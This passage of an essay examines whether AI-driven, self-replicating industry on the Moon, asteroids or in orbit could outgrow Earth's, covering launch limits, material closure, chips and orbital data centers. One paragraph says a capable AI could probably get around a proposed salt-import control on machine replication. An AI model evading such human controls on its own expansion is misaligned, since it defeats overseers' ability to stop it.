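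Ships also have to wait for the planets and asteroids to line up. Earth and Ceres return to the same relative position about every 15 months. The wait can be much longer for an asteroid whose orbit is close to Earth's, because the two move around the Sun at nearly the same rate. If the asteroid takes 1.1 years to orbit the Sun, the best opportunity comes once every 11 years. So the asteroids that need the least propellant to reach are often the hardest to visit regularly, though an AI could choose among thousands of them.

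Better engines only partly solve the problem. An ion engine uses electricity to throw out gas at 30 km/s or more, so a ship could reach the asteroid belt with less than a tonne of propellant for each tonne delivered. But its thrust is tiny, so trips are slow. NASA's Dawn spacecraft, which used ion engines, took seven and a half years to reach Ceres, including more than a year in orbit around another asteroid.

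A factory that makes all its own parts is delayed by the trip only once. A seed that spends two years traveling to an asteroid finishes two years later, a small delay in a plan with 23 yearly doublings. But a factory that imports its chips has to wait for every shipment. If it doubles every year, it will grow about 2.4-fold while a shipment is on its way to Ceres, so Earth must send chips for machines that don't exist yet. A part that breaks just after a ship has left could take two and a half years to replace.

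Robots at Ceres would also be harder to control. Radio signals take about 15 to 30 minutes to get there, so nobody on Earth could steer a robot as an operator could on the Moon. An AI running on computers at the site could avoid this delay, but the computers would add chips to the cargo. Unless machines at the asteroids grew much faster than those on the Moon, these delays make the Moon the better place for a first seed.

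### Mass drivers

A lunar factory can ship its products with mass drivers, an option Earth lacks. In the 1970s, O'Neill proposed using them to supply his orbital colonies with lunar soil. He and Henry Kolm, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a working model with students in 1976 and 1977. It accelerated a small bucket at about 33 g, or 33 times Earth's gravity. A later prototype from O'Neill's Space Studies Institute reached about 1,800 g.

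The length of the track depends on the acceleration a and the final speed v:

L = v² / 2a

At 1,800 g, a load reaches the Moon's escape speed in 160 meters of track. At 33 g the track has to be almost 9 kilometers long, and at 10 g about 29 kilometers. Soil and metal bars can stand the highest accelerations, and so can some electronics, since armies fire guided shells from cannons. A thin solar panel or a large radiator probably could not, unless the factory shipped the raw material for assembly elsewhere.

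SpaceX's plan to launch finished satellites from the Moon would require a long track that accelerates them gently. Building it would be a much bigger project than building the short track O'Neill's group had in mind for launching soil.

Supporters of mass drivers claimed that one could launch 600,000 tonnes a year, 200 times what all the world's rockets put into orbit in 2025. Launching at that rate, 19 kilograms a second, would take a minimum of about 53 megawatts, before electrical losses. That is about 30 times the power of the 100-tonne seed factory, so a lunar industry would have to grow considerably before it could run a mass driver at full capacity.

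The cargo also has to be caught. An error of one centimeter per second in a load's speed puts it nearly two kilometers off course after two days, and small loads would arrive every few seconds. The prototypes tested acceleration over short distances, but nobody has tested aiming or catching on anything like this scale. The physics is sound, but 600,000 tonnes is still a design figure, as is Starship's 100 tonnes.

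A mass driver on the Moon helps only after the first seed has arrived and the Moon has something to export. It then makes expansion from the Moon far cheaper than expansion from Earth. Launching its claimed output from Earth would take 6,000 full Starship flights a year just to reach low orbit.

### Propellant from the Moon

Lunar industry could also reduce launches from Earth by supplying rocket propellant. Engineers have disagreed for years about whether this would pay. Metzger (2023) reviews one study that found lunar propellant 97% more expensive than propellant from Earth, and another that reworked it with larger, more efficient equipment and found the cost well below the commercial price. He argues that several of the negative studies were based on a single mining method, or on an inefficient way of getting equipment to the Moon, but drew conclusions about lunar propellant in general.

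He starts with the difference in gravity between Earth and the Moon. At best, about 2% of a rocket's launch mass can reach a high transfer orbit as cargo from Earth, compared with about 48% from the Moon, or 24 times as much. Lunar propellant can therefore compete in that orbit if working on the Moon raises costs less than 24-fold. The added costs include carrying equipment there, mining ice in the cold and replacing machines that no one is there to repair.

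Whether propellant made on the Moon is cheaper than propellant launched from Earth depends mostly on two ratios. The first is the cost of landing a kilogram of equipment on the Moon compared with launching a kilogram to low orbit. The second is the mass of propellant the equipment produces in its lifetime compared with its own mass. If landing costs five times as much as launching, and the equipment produces 100 times its mass, transporting the equipment adds only 5% of the launch cost to each kilogram of propellant. If the equipment produced only five times its mass, transporting it would by itself cost as much as launching the propellant from Earth to low orbit.

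Metzger finds that the best method, which heats icy ground under a tent and collects the vapor, achieves about ten times the required production ratio, even for customers in low Earth orbit. Strip mining is closer to that threshold. He concludes that lunar propellant will be commercially viable, but he assumes that each technology will perform as its designers say. Most of these technologies are immature, and nobody knows exactly where the ice is or what state it is in.

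Cheaper rockets also make it cheaper to send mining equipment, so they do not necessarily make lunar mining unprofitable. But they do not reduce the cost of building that equipment. If Starship reached $185 per kilogram, the price of reliable lunar machines could matter more than the price of launching them.

Lunar propellant can be worth using even if it costs more than propellant from Earth. When launches are scarce, each tonne of propellant launched from Earth displaces a tonne of other cargo. In Metzger's example, a launch company pays 40% more for lunar propellant but is still better off, because it can use the freed rockets to send machinery to Mars sooner. He estimates that lunar propellant could cut the number of launches needed for a Mars settlement by up to a factor of nine.

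An AI shipping machines to the Moon would also have reason to use oxygen made there. Nine of the ten launches needed to land a 100-tonne seed carry only propellant, and 78% of that propellant is oxygen, which is abundant in lunar rock. If a small factory on the Moon could deliver the oxygen to Earth orbit, two tankers of methane from Earth would be enough, and the ten launches would fall to three. A seed sent early could therefore more than triple the cargo that Earth's rockets deliver later, even if it made no machines. Delivering the oxygen to low orbit would take either a lot of extra propellant or a heat shield for braking in the upper atmosphere, so the advantage would come only after the lunar plant had grown well beyond its first size.

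## Whether a factory in space can make all its own parts

A factory on the Moon would keep needing launches for as long as any of its parts came from Earth. If 5% of each new factory's mass had to come from Earth, building a million tonnes of factories would require sending 50,000 tonnes. Landing that much would take about 5,000 Starship flights, or about 67 years of the world's launches at the 2025 rate.

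A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year would reach the limit after a little over seven years, if launch capacity stayed at its 2025 level. The rockets of 2025 could have delivered about 750 tonnes to the Moon in a year, enough for the industry to add 15,000 tonnes a year. Once it reached that rate, its growth would no longer be exponential. If launch capacity instead doubled every two years, the industry would reach the limit after about 14 years, at a little over two million tonnes, and could then grow only as fast as the rocket industry on Earth.

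If launch capacity stays constant, halving the share of mass imported from Earth lets a space industry double only once more before imports limit its growth. To add a billion tonnes a year with 750 tonnes of imports, the industry would have to make all but about a millionth of that mass itself.

Importing parts from Earth also sets a minimum cost. Alex Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), assumes that landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million. If a one-tonne seed factory led to a million copies with no imported parts, the landing cost would average $2 per kilogram of factory. But if every copy needed 5% of its mass from Earth at the same price, the cost could never fall below $100,000 per kilogram.

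Imported parts also wear out. If they last ten years, a million-tonne industry with 5% of its mass imported needs 5,000 tonnes of replacement parts a year just to stay the same size. So a factory that can make 95% of its own mass is enough to start a space industry, but not to build one that outgrows Earth's.

### What a factory has to supply

Freitas and Zachary's three kinds of closure cover matter, energy and information. Matter involves two separate problems, since having the right elements is not the same as having the right parts. That gives four questions:

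- Can the factory get every chemical element it contains from local rock and ice?
- Can it turn those elements into every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts?
- Can it build enough power equipment to run itself and its copies?
- Can it control and repair itself without instructions from Earth?

The 1980 design has a fairly good energy supply. If the factory ran at 1.7 megawatts all year, it would have about 540 MJ for each kilogram of new factory, roughly ten times the electricity that smelters on Earth use to make a kilogram of aluminum. Running only in daylight would halve that. An AI on site could control the factory, but it would need computers, so whether the factory can meet its own information needs depends largely on whether it can make chips.

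Freitas and Gilbreath add that a factory must make enough of everything, fast enough. To show how much rejected parts matter, *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) takes the published performance of a first set of lunar equipment, which matches that of Metzger's first set, and supposes that a fifth of the output fails inspection. Metzger's set would then make about 20 tonnes of good parts a year instead of 25, and would need a year to build its successor instead of nine months.

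Parts are harder to count than elements because each new machine can add parts that need further machines. Freitas and Zachary describe when this process ends. If making each kind of part requires r new kinds on average, a design that starts with N kinds ends up with

N × (1 + r + r² + …) = N / (1 − r)

Suppose that making each kind of part requires, on average, r new kinds of part. A design that starts with 1,000 kinds then grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5, and to 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. We know a complete list exists because people on Earth build all their machines with other machines. But Earth's economy contains hundreds of industries, and Freitas and Zachary admit that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient economy could be.

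### The elements in lunar soil

The 1980 team calculated how much soil a factory would have to process to get each element:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. R is the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of factory. Iron makes up about 13% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so R would be about 4 for a factory that was half iron. Copper makes up 14 parts per million, so R would be about 750 for a factory that was 1% copper.

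The team assumed that the plant would extract every element from the same soil, so that the element with the highest R would set the total. It then compared three lists of materials:

| What the factory consists of | Elements | Soil per kg of factory, for full closure | Soil for a 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |
| The average mix of non-fuel minerals Americans used in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,000 tonnes |
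| The materials US industry used in 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,000 tonnes |

With any of these lists, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply more than 90% of the factory's mass. Nearly all the digging is for the last few percent. A 100-tonne factory built from the elements on the longest list would have to process eight times its own mass in soil every day to copy itself in a year. The team therefore recommended either importing the last 5 to 10% or designing the factory around a few common elements.

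The appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* explains how the study's team chose its 18 elements. The team started with the elements in the factory's metals, ceramics and electronics, added any others the chemical plant would need to produce them, and repeated this until the list stopped growing. The team expected the simpler lunar plants in earlier studies, which extracted about six elements, to supply only 60 to 90% of a factory's materials.

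Hydrogen was the tightest constraint. In a year the factory would process about 4,000 tonnes of soil, which contains 200 kilograms of hydrogen. The team's chemical processes would tie up 95% of that, leaving 5% to cover losses, so one serious leak could stop the factory from copying itself. The easiest solution would be to send hydrogen from Earth, since 200 kilograms is only 0.2% of the factory's mass.

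The team also assumed that the plant would recover 93% of every element, however rare. If it recovered only a tenth of the scarcest one, the soil needed would rise from 45 kilograms to about 420. The plant's chemical section could also take up most of a 100-tonne seed. The appendix gives a range of 18 to 78 tonnes, scaled from other designs, and the upper figure would leave only 22 tonnes for everything else.

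### Where the missing elements are

A tonne of soil from the Moon's dark plains contains only about 100 grams of carbon, 95 of nitrogen and 55 of hydrogen. Much of this came from the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, and heating the soil releases it. The poles are probably much richer in these elements. When NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into a dark crater near the south pole in 2009, the debris contained roughly 5% water, with some ammonia and carbon compounds. Soil with that much water would have about 100 times as much hydrogen as ordinary lunar soil.

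Carbon-rich asteroids could supply all three elements. Samples that a NASA spacecraft brought back from one of them, Bennu, contain nearly 5% carbon and about 0.25% nitrogen. Lunar soil has about 450 times less carbon and 25 times less nitrogen.

Metallic asteroids contain iron, nickel and cobalt, and Ellery expects them to contain tungsten and selenium too. He suggests that a lunar factory might be able to get these elements on the Moon, because asteroids have been hitting it for billions of years. Magnetic rock near the rim of a huge crater at the south pole may contain the remains of an asteroid. Machines would have to find the metal and drill for it, which is harder than scooping up soil, but the factory would need only small amounts.

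Scarce elements therefore limit where a factory can go and how it must be designed, but they don't seem to rule one out. Turning the necessary elements into working machines is harder than finding them.

### From elements to parts

The 1980 team did not show that its factory could make all its own parts. According to another appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, showing this properly would have required a list of every screw, spring and shaft, and tens of thousands of hours of work. Instead, the team listed the common types of machine part and argued that four processes could make most of them: casting in plaster molds, depositing metal vapor, drawing fibers from molten rock, and cutting with lasers.

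The team guessed that the average part would weigh 0.1 kilograms, so a 100-tonne seed would contain about a million parts. If the designers used each kind of part about 1,000 times, the factory would need to make only about 1,000 kinds. A casting robot would make 100 molds every 52 minutes, or about one every 30 seconds. This looks achievable for brackets and gears. But the average is little help in judging whether the factory could make the difficult parts, such as precise bearings, sensors and the lasers themselves, and a robot that lacks one sensor may be useless.

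Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed an orbiting plant that would turn lunar material into one giant solar power satellite a year. Smith (1980) describes the design in *Off Planet Industry*, an article for the space settlement magazine *L5 News*. About 4,400 of the 100,000 tonnes the plant produced each year would come from Earth, and workers would add another 3,400 tonnes of Earth-made components when they assembled the satellite. Smith concludes that roughly 90% of the satellite would be lunar material.

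The plant's yearly imports, including what it would waste, were:

| From Earth | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Parts for klystrons, the tubes that produce microwaves | 3,500 |
| Parts for voltage converters | 700 |
| Heat-resistant plastic tape | 420 |
| Foaming agents | 240 |
| Dopants, the traces of other elements that make silicon work in solar cells | 21 |

The 21 tonnes of dopants would be enough for 44,000 tonnes of solar cells. Imports needed in such small amounts would hardly be worth making in space. Klystron parts make up more than two thirds of all imports, so learning to make that one product could greatly reduce the total.

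The 90% figure applies to the satellites, not to the plant that makes them. The plant was designed to have about 60 kinds of machine and a crew of 440, and it did not have to reproduce either. Freitas and Zachary make the same point about the 90 to 96% closure in earlier studies, which covered plants that made products but not copies of themselves. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a complete factory based on a full list of its parts.

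### Why chips are the hard case

A modern chip plant needs silicon with less than about one foreign atom per billion, extremely pure water and gases, and air almost free of dust. Making a chip takes around three months and hundreds of steps. The most difficult step is lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. One of these machines has about 100,000 parts and weighs more than 100 tonnes, which is more than the entire 1980 seed factory. ASML buys from around 5,000 suppliers.

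The 1980 team set aside seven tonnes and 20 kilowatts for making electronics. An advanced processor then had under 100,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. A large AI processor now has about 100 billion, so the task has become much harder. Ellery estimates that a chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 physical and chemical processes. He considers such a plant "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating factory.

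But finished chips weigh very little. The bare silicon in one of the largest processors weighs about 1.4 grams, so a tonne would be enough for about 700,000 of them, not counting packaging and circuit boards. If chips were 0.01% of a factory's mass and everything else were made locally, a million tonnes of factory would need only 100 tonnes of imports. Launches at the 2025 rate could then support growth of 7.5 million tonnes a year, nine doublings beyond the limit with 5% imports. Importing bare chips instead of whole boxes of electronics would therefore raise the limit a great deal, even if the factory never made its own chips.

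This works less well if the industry's purpose is computing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a published plan like Musk's for building AI satellites on the Moon, and lists mass production of chips for space as a separate effort. If each large processor uses a kilowatt, even Musk's lower figure of 500 terawatts a year would take 500 billion processors. Their silicon alone would weigh 700,000 tonnes, about 50 times as much as all the silicon wafers the world produces in a year. Unless factories on the Moon could make the chips, Earth would have to expand its chip industry enormously.

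Whoever controlled the chip plants could also stop the growth in space. Ellery wants to keep this kind of control. His lunar plant would use sodium and chlorine shipped from Earth as salt, so that people could stop machines from copying themselves out of control. This might restrain a simple machine, but probably not a capable AI, because lunar soil contains some of both elements and the 1980 design already included equipment to extract them.

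### Electronics without a chip plant

Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes, which a lunar workshop could make. He argues that a factory can make all its own parts only if it uses fewer kinds of material, part and process, and he bases his design on two devices, the vacuum tube and the electric motor.

Motors drive pumps, drills, wheels, lathes and 3D printers, so a printer that could make a complete motor could also make most other machines. Ellery would make most parts from iron. Heating the lunar mineral ilmenite with hydrogen to about 900 °C yields iron, titanium oxide and water. Splitting the water gives oxygen and returns the hydrogen for reuse. Because carbon is scarce, he would use silicone, a plastic based partly on silicon, and only where wires and motors need flexible insulation.

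A vacuum tube controls a current of electrons that flows from a hot metal surface through a vacuum, so it can amplify a signal or act as a switch. It needs mainly glass, nickel and tungsten. Tubes tolerate radiation better than chips do, and one in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours, more than 26 years. Tubes could also help with the largest import in the MIT study, since a klystron is a kind of vacuum tube.

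Ellery would print small circuits, each designed for one job and imitating a few nerve cells, rather than build an ordinary computer from tubes. To test the idea, his group built a circuit with two artificial neurons, which steered a small robot around obstacles. The group had not yet printed such circuits or a working motor, although it had printed the steel layers for a motor's core. Ellery saw no fundamental barrier, but he expected the later steps of organizing the whole system to be just as hard.

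Ellery's electronics could probably run pumps and simple robots, but not an advanced AI. A large AI processor built with a 10-gram, one-watt vacuum tube in place of each transistor would weigh a million tonnes and use 100 gigawatts. Ellery thinks tubes could become much smaller, though nobody has shown this. Until then, a factory with his electronics would come closer to making all its own parts, but it would still need a smarter controller, either on Earth or running on imported chips.

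As a compromise, the factory could make older kinds of chip and import modern ones only for the AI. Processors from the 1990s had a few million transistors, which is plenty for controlling motors and furnaces, and plants printed them with much simpler lithography. But even a 1990s plant was large and depended on many suppliers, so it would need a thorough redesign before it could work on the Moon.

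*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) develops the approach further, though still only on paper. It claims that a lunar industry that recycled its chemicals could achieve full physical closure if it also used material from asteroids. It favors simple technology and proposes nuclear reactors that use lunar resources, so that the machines could work through the lunar night.

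### Copying most of a machine

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein propose a less ambitious spacecraft that would copy only part of itself. They choose technology for each part of a probe weighing less than 100 kilograms, based on the needs of an exploration mission, and estimate how much of the probe could be copied with current or near-term methods. They also work out when such probes would become cheaper than ordinary ones and set out steps toward full replication.

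A probe that can make only some of its own parts can still produce many copies of itself. Suppose it makes a share c of each copy's mass from local material and carries spare imported parts equal to its own mass. It can then make 1 / (1 − c) copies, which is 10 if c is 90% and 100 if c is 99%. But those copies cannot make more copies unless they are sent more parts. That is good enough for exploration, where a hundred probes may be plenty, but not for an industry of a billion tonnes.

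*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) also suggests starting with partial replication and completing it gradually as the infrastructure grows, which is how Metzger's generations work. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* likewise treats growth with imported components as a useful intermediate stage. It considers making a limited range of products off Earth a credible project for the next few decades. An industry that could run unattended would also have to renew its own precision equipment.

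These schedules are for human engineers, and AI engineers could shorten them. But even a factory with a limited range of products, which is the easier part of the task, does not exist yet.

### What engineers have demonstrated

The best test of oxygen production away from Earth took place on Mars, where a device on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from carbon dioxide in the air between 2021 and 2023. The Moon has almost no air, so machines there will have to extract oxygen from rock or ice. Laboratories on Earth have extracted it from real and simulated lunar soil.

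Space Applications' *Product Sheet ALCHEMIST* (2024) describes a European device for testing the ilmenite reaction on the Moon. The device weighs up to 120 kilograms and would make up to 100 grams of water, less than a thousandth of its mass. The seed factory of 1980 was supposed to make its own mass in products every year, though a test device does not have to be efficient.

Blue Origin reported in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil. It melted the soil and used an electric current to separate out silicon and metals. In 2025, researchers in Germany melted simulated soil into glass and used it as the base for another type of solar cell. The glass made up almost all of the cell's mass, so they estimated that importing only the active layer would cut the cargo by about 99%. That layer contains lead and iodine, and iodine makes up only about two parts per billion of lunar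 soil. Making these cells on the Moon would therefore probably always require importing a small amount of material.

These results are weaker evidence for closure than they seem. The simulated soil comes from rocks on Earth, and the laboratories bought their furnaces and had technicians run them. To show closure in solar cells, the machines would also have to make the furnace and its electrodes.

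Machines that copy themselves have made less progress. The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, prints its own plastic parts, but people must supply its metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors, and assemble it. At Cornell University in 2005, robots made of identical cubes assembled copies of themselves, but people had to supply the cubes ready-made. Printers on the International Space Station have made plastic and metal objects from material brought from Earth.

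Each of these machines does one part of the job, but nobody has connected them, even on Earth, into a system that builds a copy of itself from rock. The failures that matter most for closure, such as a worn seal that no machine in the factory can replace, would appear only after a complete system had run for a long time.

### Could a better engineer close the gap?

The main reply is that all these difficulties come from human engineering. A far more capable AI might design a compact factory that makes everything it needs, without a chip industry or hundreds of suppliers.

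Part of this reply needs no new science. The 1980 team skipped its parts list because compiling it would have taken tens of thousands of hours. A thousand AI engineers working at human speed could do 40,000 hours of work in 40 hours. They could also redesign every machine to use fewer elements and fewer kinds of part, which no company on Earth has much reason to do. They would still need to build prototypes and see how they wear in vacuum and dust, which would take longer than the design. But they could do most of this work in test chambers on Earth without first enlarging Earth's economy.

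A more radical version relies on biology. Bacteria copy themselves, and some live on little more than sunlight, water, air and a few minerals. A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and its genetic instructions take up around 10 million bits, compared with 272 billion for the description of the 1980 seed. So physics doesn't require a self-copying system to be large. But *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) criticizes the habit of imagining a self-replicating machine as a single object like a bacterium. It expects a collection of different machines that can copy themselves together, which is a fair description of any factory based on today's technology.

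But life as we know it is poorly suited to lunar soil, because about half the dry mass of a cell is carbon and the soil contains very little. By the 1980 team's formula, a kilogram of dry cells would take about 5,200 kilograms of soil, more than a kilogram of the 84-element factory would need. Eleven kilograms of material like Bennu's would supply the same carbon. A biological factory would therefore do much better on a carbon-rich asteroid, or perhaps in the polar ice, but it would need warm liquid water in either place.

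Cells also produce mainly more cells. An AI that wanted solar panels, computers and mass drivers would have to engineer organisms that could make them, or use organisms to supply a more ordinary factory. Machines that built things molecule by molecule might avoid both problems, and could perhaps make circuits without lithography. Biology makes such machines more believable, but we can't infer from it how long they would take to invent or whether they could work with dry rock. Someone who expects an AI to have them within months has good reason to dismiss the chip problem, but the problem remains for anyone who expects the AI to begin with the factories of the 2020s.

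The technology for a compact factory would apply on Earth as much as in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same comparison with fruit flies as Davidson and Hadshar, and extends it to industry as a whole. Suppose such technology cut the doubling time from one year to six months on Earth and from two years to one year on the Moon. Waiting for ten doublings on Earth would still be faster, but by five years instead of ten.

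Full closure, the ability of a factory to make all its own parts, helps much more in space than on Earth. A factory in Ohio gains little from making its own chips because it can buy them, while a factory on the Moon that made its own would no longer have to wait for launches. Faster copying, however, helps in both places. If the fast machines resembled living things, Earth might gain more from them, because it has the liquid water, carbon and nitrogen they would need.

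## Energy: sunlight in orbit, sunlight on the ground, and Earth's heat limit

Energy is the one input a factory could get more easily in space than on Earth. Sunlight in orbit is stronger and almost continuous, which helps space industry from the start, though less than its supporters often claim. Earth can also shed only a limited amount of heat. That limit matters only after energy use has grown many times over, but then it stops further growth on the ground.

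### A square meter of sunlight

Above the atmosphere, a panel that faces the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square meter. Night, clouds and low sun reduce the average on the ground to roughly 150 to 250 watts, depending on the site.

The best orbits near Earth for solar power follow the line between day and night, so a satellite there is almost always in sunlight. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, estimate that a satellite in such a dawn-dusk orbit spends at most 35 minutes a day in Earth's shadow. In most low orbits, a satellite would be in sunlight only about 60% of the time and would need large batteries. The table compares these orbits with other places an AI might build, assuming panels that turn 22% of sunlight into electricity.

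| Where the panel is | Average sunlight, W/m² | Electricity, W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk orbit | about 1,350 | 300 |
| Near a lunar pole, turning with the Sun, lit 70% of the time | 950 | 210 |
| Ordinary low orbit | 800 | 180 |
| Moon's equator, lying flat | 430 | 95 |
| Ground on Earth | 150 to 250 | 33 to 55 |
| Asteroid belt, as far out as Ceres | 180 | 40 |

Sunlight weakens with the square of distance from the Sun, so a panel at Ceres produces no more power than one on the ground on Earth. An industry that moved from the Moon to the belt, as Metzger's team wants, would need about 7.6 times the panel area it needed in Earth orbit, unless it used mirrors or nuclear reactors.

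A solar panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much energy as one at middle latitudes, according to the Google study *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the advantage at three to five times over a good site on the ground. Both estimates can be right because they use different ground sites, and a desert panel that turns to follow the Sun can average more than 300 watts per square meter. An AI free to build anywhere would start with the deserts, so the lower ratio is the fairer comparison until good land runs out.

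### What the orbital panel costs extra

Almost all the electricity a satellite uses turns into heat, which it has to radiate away. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, uses the standard formula

P = A × σ × T⁴

where P is the heat radiated, A the radiator's area counting both faces, T its temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 370 K (97 °C), which Elon Musk gives as a working temperature for AI chips, each square meter of surface radiates about 1,060 watts. A satellite using 120 kilowatts would need about 57 square meters of two-sided radiator, much less than the area of its solar panels.

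The radiator's weight is harder to keep down. The International Space Station's radiators emit 70 kilowatts of heat from 325 square meters, according to Nishball and colleagues, and cost $340 million to $500 million. Forethought estimates that they remove about 13 watts per kilogram, while carbon-fiber panels could remove 170 to 360. Radiators for 120 kilowatts would therefore weigh more than nine tonnes with the station's design, or 330 to 700 kilograms with carbon fiber. Engineers have made prototypes of the new material, but nobody has flown radiators like these at the size a data center needs.

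Radiation damages both chips and solar cells. Google's team fired protons at one of its AI chips and the server that runs it. The memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, more than twice the roughly 750 rads the team expected a shielded chip to receive over five years in orbit. The rest of the chip still worked at 15,000 rads. These results are encouraging, though stray particles will also cause occasional errors in calculations. Solar cells in low orbit typically lose a few percent of their output each year.

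Repairs are a bigger problem than radiation. Nishball and colleagues say 3 to 6% of the AI chips in a cluster on Earth need human attention every year. In orbit, unless robots can replace a failed chip, the panels and radiators that served it go to waste too. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center would lose 9% of its computing power a year, and that its owner would have to launch about 40% more supporting hardware over its life to compensate. Most planners expect a satellite to last about five years. An AI with good repair robots could do better, but it would have to launch the robots and spare parts too.

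### Energy payback

Energy payback time is how long a panel takes to generate the energy used to make and install it. SpaceX's figures for AI1, its first design for a data center satellite, allow a rough estimate of it. BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* lists a 150-kilowatt solar array that produces 250 watts per square meter, an average output of 120 kilowatts, and 70 kilowatts per ton of satellite. The array must therefore cover about 600 square meters, and the whole satellite must weigh around 2.1 tonnes.

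Starship burns about 50 kilograms of propellant per kilogram of cargo at its planned payload of 100 tonnes. That is more than the 10 to 30 that the astronomer Aaron Boley gives in KALW's *Google’s Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026). About 11 of the 50 kilograms are methane, which holds 50 MJ per kilogram. Including the electricity for making and chilling the oxygen, launching a kilogram of cargo takes about 600 MJ.

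- Launching the satellite takes 2,140 kg × 600 MJ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² joules. At 120 kilowatts, it generates this much in about four months.
- Making ordinary silicon panels takes very roughly 2,500 MJ per square meter, or 1.5 × 10¹² joules for the whole array. The satellite needs about five months to generate that.

The total energy payback time is about nine months. Throwing Starship away after one flight would add about six weeks, because of the energy needed to make its steel. The estimate leaves out the chips, which would take about the same energy to make wherever they ran. It also counts a joule of fuel as equal to a joule of electricity. A power station would turn only about half of the fuel's energy into electricity, so correcting this would shorten the payback time.

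By the same count, a panel on the ground that averages 44 watts per square meter takes about 22 months to generate the energy used to make it. The orbital panel takes less than half as long to recover the energy used for both its manufacture and its launch. But if the ground panel lasts 30 years, it generates about 17 times the energy that went into it, compared with about seven times for an orbital panel that lasts five years.

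The quick payback matters more in a fast-growing economy. If industry doubles every year, a unit of energy today is worth twice as much as one next year, because the machines it helps build will have doubled by then. A panel that lasted forever would therefore produce 31/32, or 97%, of its total value in its first five years. A short panel life matters little to an AI trying to expand this quickly, although it would be a serious drawback for an ordinary power company.

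Launching mass from Earth to low orbit also takes about as much energy as making the same mass on the Moon. Launch takes 600 MJ per kilogram, while the 1980 lunar factory would have had about 540 MJ available for each kilogram it made. Making panels on the Moon would therefore reduce rocket launches more than it would reduce energy use.

### Data centers in orbit

Data centers are the best current test of solar power in space because they can use electricity where they generate it and send only data to the ground.

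Google's Project Suncatcher would fly clusters of laser-linked satellites carrying the company's AI chips. An example in Google's study has 81 satellites within one kilometer of the cluster's center. Google estimates that orbit could start to compete once launch costs fall to about $200 per kilogram. At that price, launching a satellite equivalent to one of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt of power, with the cost spread over five years. US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year on electricity. At $3,600 per kilogram, the study's figure for 2025, launch would cost $14,700 per kilowatt a year.

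This compares launch costs alone with electricity bills alone. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite, including its panels and radiators, and the paper says it is not a full economic analysis. The paper projects that the launch price will reach $200 by about 2035 if it keeps falling by about 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. That would take about 180 Starship launches a year, each carrying 200 tonnes, twice the planned load of the current version.

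Google launched a prototype satellite on October 1, 2026. Its four chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The radiators are among the satellite's heaviest parts. Its solar arrays generate around one kilowatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, so it is a better test of whether the chips survive than of cost. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links.

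SpaceX's satellites would be much larger. AI1, which the company revealed in June 2026, would be 70 meters across and carry about one rack of AI servers, according to TechSpot (2026). Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) reports that a million of them would supply 120 gigawatts. That is about a quarter of the average US electricity supply, but only 0.6% of the energy humanity uses.

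The design has since grown to about 250 kilowatts per satellite, a figure a SpaceX executive gave in October, and Musk says the first could launch in the third quarter of 2027, according to ETN's *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*. Monitorul de Galati's *SpaceX vrea să lanseze până la un milion de sateliţi* describes two-sided radiators with an area of about 110 square meters. By van Berkel's formula, they would have to run at about 103 °C to shed 250 kilowatts. That is hotter than the working temperature Musk gives for the chips, so SpaceX would need to reach peak power only briefly or use heat pumps to run the radiators hotter than the chips.

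On November 25, the US communications regulator conditionally approved a million of these satellites, none of which has flown yet. SpaceX must have the first one working by November 2033, 100,000 in orbit by 2035 and at least 500,000 by 2038, according to *SpaceX primește aprobarea pentru un milion de sateliți* (2026). On December 1, the chip designer Nvidia announced a server rack it had designed with SpaceX for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

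### What independent estimates conclude

Forethought is fairly optimistic. It estimated in May 2026 that solar power in orbit would become cheaper than off-grid solar power on Earth at about $250 per kilogram launched, and cheaper than any source on Earth at about $50. For complete data centers, it compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years:

| Data center | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
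| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Earth, own solar panels and batteries | 42.5 |
| Earth, own solar panels and gas | 36.8 |
| Orbit, $250 per kg | 48.2 |
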